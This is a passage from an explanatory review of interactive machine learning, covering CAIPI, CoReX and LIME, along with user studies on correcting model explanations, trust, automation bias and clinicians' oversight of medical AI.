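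This was a weak test of whether correction can repair wrong reasons, because nobody had planted a false clue and the network was already right about 96% of the time without corrected explanations, which left little to improve. The counterexamples may also have been unhelpful, since they moved body parts around the frame while the test images were mostly centred.

Slany and colleagues built an interface in which a clinician could mark the relevant part of a scan, but they did not test it with clinicians. They themselves marked the correct regions in the test images, and they do not say who supplied the corrections during training.

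### When counterexamples help

In the 2025 thesis, Slany examined mathematically why counterexamples do not always help. The analysis covers random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. Slany found that counterexamples make the model's boundary between classes more likely to move, but don't ensure that it moves in the right direction.

One cause is correcting an untypical scan, because copies of it give the model several more outliers to learn from. Slany therefore added a filter that checks whether an image is representative of the data before making counterexamples from it. In a simulation, the filter could distinguish helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones. The filter could be a drawback in medicine, where an expert may most want to correct the unusual cases.

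Slany also improved CAIPI's performance on images by using generative models to make counterexamples that were more plausible than cut-out organs. Another version, FairCAIPI, reduces bias in models that classify data in tables, such as bias against a group of people.

Another problem is that a user's correction can carry so little weight among the other training data that the retrained model does not reflect it. Slany called this "catastrophic feedback forgetting". In Aleph, a constraint always takes effect, because the program rejects every rule that violates it. Slany's remedy, HyXIML, also uses logic, combining a statistical model's predictions with conclusions from probabilistic rules. It works on tables, and Slany left a version for images to future research. The thesis also proposes new user interfaces, which Slany did not evaluate systematically.

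### Drawing rules out of a network

CAIPI users can mark a region, but they cannot say that a tumour has to touch fat. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, tried to recover such relations from an image network. Each of the network's filters responds to some visual feature. Their method, CoReX, measures how much each filter contributed to a classification and keeps the most relevant ones as "concepts". It then finds where these concepts are in the image and how their positions relate, such as one being above another. Aleph learns rules from the concepts and relations.

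An illustrative rule for telling teapots from vases is that an image shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle, though this works only for teapots facing right. The filters have no names, so a person has to look at typical images and decide that a particular filter means "spout".

Aleph's positive examples are the images that the network assigned to the class, so the rules are meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes. Finzel and colleagues measured how well they did so by fidelity, the share of images that the rules and the network classified the same way. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100% on four data sets: faces with scrambled features, photographs of women and men, teapots and vases, and colon tissue with and without cancer.

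They also tested whether the network depended on the concepts in the rules. They switched off the filters that CoReX had judged irrelevant, then also those for the concepts in the rules, and compared the network's F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. On test images of scrambled faces, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so the network relied on these concepts.

The rules agreed with the network on 99.8% of the test images of colon tissue, yet the network scored 0.9367 both with and without the seven concepts that the rules used. The network may have used these concepts and had others to fall back on, or it may have relied on something else all along, and a pathologist could not tell which from the rules.

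Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird experts to rank explanations for images of sparrows and blackbirds, because they expected bird experts to be easier to find than experts in fields such as medicine. The experts preferred pictures combined with words to either alone, though they agreed with one another much less about the blackbirds than about the sparrows.

### Correcting an explanation without correcting the network

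LearnWithME's explanations are faithful because they state the model's own rules. Explaining a neural network requires a separate method, and the explanation can be wrong even if the network's output is right.

LIME shows how this can happen. If *f(z)* is the network's output for a partly hidden copy *z* of the image, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

> Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

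The squared term is the difference between the two models' outputs, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. The user sees *g*, which only approximates the network near this one image. Slany cites a finding that LIME's explanations vary considerably with the method used to divide the image into patches. A CAIPI user may therefore correct a fault that the network doesn't have, or approve an explanation that hides a real one. CAIPI does at least retrain the network after a correction.

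A correction in CoReX can change the explanation without changing the network. In the photographs of women and men, Finzel and colleagues noticed that one rule relied on an artefact at the border of an image. They added a constraint forbidding this, and Aleph learned new rules that covered all the previous examples except the one with the artefact. They considered this a success because the rules no longer used a bad reason. But the network still classified that image as before, so the new rules, though more sensible, no longer matched its output there and were a less faithful explanation of it.

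CoReX can also change the network directly by switching off the filter for an unwanted concept. This affects every image, including those where the filter was useful, so Finzel and colleagues suggest trying a constraint on the rules first when only a few cases are wrong.

To find out whether a correction has changed the network, researchers have to test the network itself on images where the bad reason and the good one lead to different answers. Teso and Kersting did this with their coloured pixels. Researchers could test a pain detector on the same faces with different hair, but neither *CAIPI in Practice* nor the CoReX study includes such a test on medical images.

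## Experiments with people and the claim of better oversight

Schmid expects corrections to improve a model and also to make its users more likely to notice its next mistake, because people who can correct a system should be less inclined to accept its decisions blindly. The first effect can occur without the second. Most of her group's own experiments with people study the benefits of receiving explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about the second effect.

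### What Schmid claims about oversight

Schmid sets out the argument in two book chapters, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and, in German, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). She thinks diagnosis and the choice of treatment should stay with medical staff. To oversee a system, they have to be able to follow which information led to its output, so oversight requires transparency. They also have to be able to recognise a faulty diagnosis or reason, but they don't have to be able to state everything they know.

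The last step of the argument is psychological. Schmid writes in 2024 that "it can be assumed" that being able to correct a system gives people a stronger sense of control, and that this reduces the danger of blind acceptance. She cites no study for this. In 2025, she adds that people are more aware of the worth of their own skills when a system uses their corrections.

Schmid warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or without checking it. She says it can arise because people trust an apparently objective system more than themselves, or because they are under time pressure and don't question it. Explanations can make this worse, since simply having one available may reassure a user who never examines it.

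The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This is different from trusting it less. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. A physician who accepts every output gets 80 right. If she becomes suspicious and overrules a random quarter of the outputs, she rejects about 20 correct ones and only 5 wrong ones, and so gets at most 65 right. An experiment on oversight therefore has to count how often people accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, which a questionnaire about trust can't measure.

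Oversight is also becoming a legal duty in the EU. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping people stay aware of automation bias and letting them override an output. It doesn't require that people be able to correct the system's reasons. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. According to the law firm VdA, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to a diagnostic companion.

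### Explanations can help people or harm them

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran an early experiment using a standard set by the computer scientist Donald Michie. He wanted a program to teach people what it had learned, so that they would do better than they could from the data alone. Participants who saw logical rules learned by an ILP program classified new examples better.

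In a follow-up study, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that such rules can also do harm. They taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. All participants practised on sample positions and learned which moves were right. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, derived from rules that an ILP program had learned.

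The main analysis covered 58 crowdworkers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The effect of the explanations depended on how far ahead a player had to think:

- **One move from winning.** The explanations made no difference, presumably because people could see the winning move for themselves.
- **Two moves from winning.** The rule is to make a move that leaves you with two threats and your opponent with none, since your opponent can block only one of them. People who received this explanation did better than those who had only practised (p = 0.028).
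- **Three moves from winning.** People did worse after receiving the explanations (p = 0.005).

A parallel experiment with Bamberg students, only nine of whom entered the analysis, showed no clear effect.

The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and colleagues estimated from the crowdworkers' descriptions of their strategies that the workers could take in about two. The researchers concluded that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and makes the task easier than working out the answer unaided. This matters for correction too, because somebody who has misunderstood a rule is unlikely to correct it well. A pathologist can probably check a rule with four conditions, like the one for pT3, but a rule can be readable and still too long to grasp.

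In *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains*, Thaler and Schmid (2021) invented an archaeology task that was closer to the medical problem. People classified aerial views of ancient grave sites with a system's help. The relations between objects mattered, as they do in tissue scans, but nobody could know the answers beforehand. In an online experiment with 190 participants, they varied whether people received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors.

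The explanations helped people understand what the classification depended on, and they and the system together did better on new cases. People also felt more confident and trusted the system more. The better joint performance matters more for oversight, because an overall rise in trust could include more trust in the system's mistakes.

In all three experiments, people received explanations but did not correct them. The experiments support Schmid's view that verbal rules can be useful to people, at least when the rules are short. They don't test whether correcting such rules makes anyone more careful.

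### What happens when people correct a system

EluciDebug, the email sorter from 2015, let users correct its reasons, and they understood the system better as a result. But people who understand a system better may still accept its output without checking it.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied trust more directly. They showed 153 crowdworkers 90 images in three rounds, with boxes marking where a program had supposedly detected faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the images. One group only judged whether each image was marked correctly. The other also corrected the boxes and was told that the program would learn from the corrections between rounds.

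The people who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the effort of fixing a mistake makes the mistake easier to remember.

The experiment didn't measure whether participants accepted fewer wrong outputs. People who remember mistakes may be more watchful, which would support Schmid's claim of better oversight, but the participants' lower trust was not a response to lower accuracy. They also corrected the program's outputs rather than its reasons.

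Three further experiments, by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, included corrections of reasons. The table compares people who made the corrections with those who gave simpler feedback or none:

| Experiment | People | What they corrected | Trust | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | boxes around faces | lower | lower |
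| 2026, no. 1 | 107 | boxes around faces | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 2026, no. 2 | 144 | words behind a classification | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 2026, no. 3 | 94 | words behind a classification | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The abstract of the 2026 paper reports that correcting the boxes lowered trust, but the paper's analysis of its first experiment doesn't support this. However, the people who corrected boxes had a more negative impression of how the program had changed. The experiment reuses data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent repetition.

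The second and third experiments come closest to mutual explanation. A program classified short passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. The researchers had altered it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. One group of participants gave no feedback, another corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third also replaced the words with better ones. The program was right 80% of the time throughout.

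Correcting the words made no significant difference to trust, perceived accuracy, or how relevant people found the explanations. This is some evidence against a large effect on trust, but the experiments averaged 48 and 31 people per group and could have missed a small one. They are a weaker test of Schmid's assumption, because Honeycutt and colleagues didn't measure people's sense of control or their acceptance of wrong outputs. The program also didn't learn from the corrections, but the researchers pretended that it did by making people wait 45 seconds between rounds.

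People in every group, even those who gave no feedback, came to believe that the program was improving. A physician's impression that a system has improved since the last correction is therefore poor evidence that it has.

A sense of control could even make blind acceptance more likely. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. That willingness is useful if people are avoiding a good system. But a pathologist who has corrected a model many times may start to regard it as partly their own work and check it less.

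Researchers could test which effect is stronger by having some physicians correct both labels and reasons while others correct only labels. They could then compare how many planted errors each group accepts and how many correct outputs it rejects.

### Physicians who did not want rules

Clinicians may also object to the explanations themselves. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed intensive-care staff a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. Four physicians and four nurses, in separate sessions, discussed several kinds of explanation, including a simple if-then rule that was also available as a decision tree.

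Three of the physicians found the rule easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. All four considered it unsuitable for clinical work and wanted it removed. One wrote, "False security." The researchers then left the rule out of the nurses' session.

The rules only approximated the model. The physicians worried that users would think the system simpler than it was, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn rules that nobody had clinically validated. They liked a list of the data available to the system, and most also liked a ranking of the most influential values, so they were not against explanation in general.

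Schmid had given a similar warning in the Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* (2021), where she said that explanations added to a black-box model afterwards can lead people to approve its decisions without scrutiny. An ILP model avoids part of this problem because its explanations are faithful, but rules that approximate a neural network, like those of CoReX, don't. Unvalidated rules are a concern in both cases, because a rule can explain a model's decision faithfully and still be medically wrong.

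This study collected first impressions from eight people at one hospital and involved no real decisions. The physicians had also helped with earlier stages of the design. The nurses asked to be able to correct wrong input values by hand. This is a more modest kind of correction than Schmid's, which changes the learned model, but busy staff would perhaps use it more often.

### Fewer interruptions, fewer corrections

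Correcting a reason takes longer than accepting a diagnosis, and the nurses in the ventilator study already found the detailed screens too much. Schmid acknowledges that explanations can overload people and recommends giving them only when someone needs them. In 2025, Schmid suggested that a system could work in the background and show its output only when it differs from the decision the physician entered.

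This is a sensible defence against automation bias, since a physician who decides first cannot copy the system's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides some evidence for intervening selectively. In its experiments, people made decisions with an AI assistant and sometimes saw reasons against its answer. Showing these reasons only when a person's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and made final decisions 8–20% more accurate. Showing them all the time helped less, possibly because people stopped reading them closely. But the trigger in these experiments was high trust, while Schmid's would be disagreement.

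Schmid's arrangement saves little time because the physician has to reach every diagnosis unaided. It also offers no protection when the physician and the system make the same mistake.

It also fits badly with mutual explanation, which lets experts correct explanations mainly because a model can be right for the wrong reason. In those cases the physician and the system agree on the label, so the system would stay silent and the physician would never see the faulty reason. A hospital could get round this by having experts review a sample of explanations at a quieter time, including some from cases where everyone agreed.

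### Experts who disagree or are wrong

Schmid gives the example of a tissue image that one medical expert classifies as pT3 and another as pT4. When data have no clear right answer, she proposes having several people label the same cases, where possible, and analysing their labels with methods similar to those used for qualitative data.

This works better for labels than for reasons. If most of a group choose pT3, a model can learn from the majority. But if one pathologist requires every pT3 rule to mention contact with fat and another forbids it, no rule can satisfy both constraints, so Aleph finds none. Somebody then has to decide between the two pathologists, or at least find out whether they mean the same thing by "contact".

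Letting each physician train a personal version would avoid the conflict, but the model may gradually learn that physician's errors. If it shows its output only when that output differs from the physician's judgment, it will then show nothing in the cases where the physician most needs a second opinion. It would be safer for several experts to approve a constraint before it takes effect.

A single expert can also make a bad correction, as a nurse who underestimates pain might. Finzel's check, which compares the model's performance with and without the constraint, would catch some of these errors. But it depends on reliable test labels, which usually come from the same kind of experts.

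Schmid's other reply is that experts can also learn from the system. In her Science Media Center statement, she said that explanations can make experts aware of their own misjudgements. Ai and colleagues used a program to infer a player's strategy from a single move in the Island Game, in which the player had blocked an opponent instead of winning at once. They suggested that a system could use such inferences to aim its explanations at a person's particular mistakes.

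In a game, however, everyone can check which move wins. When a pathologist and a system disagree about a doubtful scan, a persuasive explanation may lead the pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. An experiment on mutual explanation would also need to count those cases.

### Generative AI

Schmid developed these ideas for systems that assign cases to classes, and wrote in 2024 that current explanation methods were not suited to generative AI. Users may want to know whether a generated text is factually correct, which sources it draws on, whether those sources are under copyright, and why it includes one piece of information and leaves out another, but they cannot learn any of this from a rule for a single class.

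In 2025, Schmid still considered this research to be at an early stage. No established method could automatically assess the quality of generated content, so people alone were responsible for checking and correcting it. She described retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer, as a way to reduce false statements. It can also help identify sources, but it doesn't explain why the model chose one fact over another.

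Some of this is dated. The chapter's example of a quality test compares school essays with texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much more capable models had replaced by late 2026. Researchers have also tried two-way explanation with language models, in the PXP sessions with chemists, but corrections in those sessions didn't carry over to later cases.

The 2025 chapter gives the example of a translation program that received the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." The German version made the developer a man, so the cleaner seemed to be the one leaving the room dirty. The error probably comes from a learned association between gender and occupation. A translator can correct the sentence in seconds, but this leaves the association in place for the next text about a developer.
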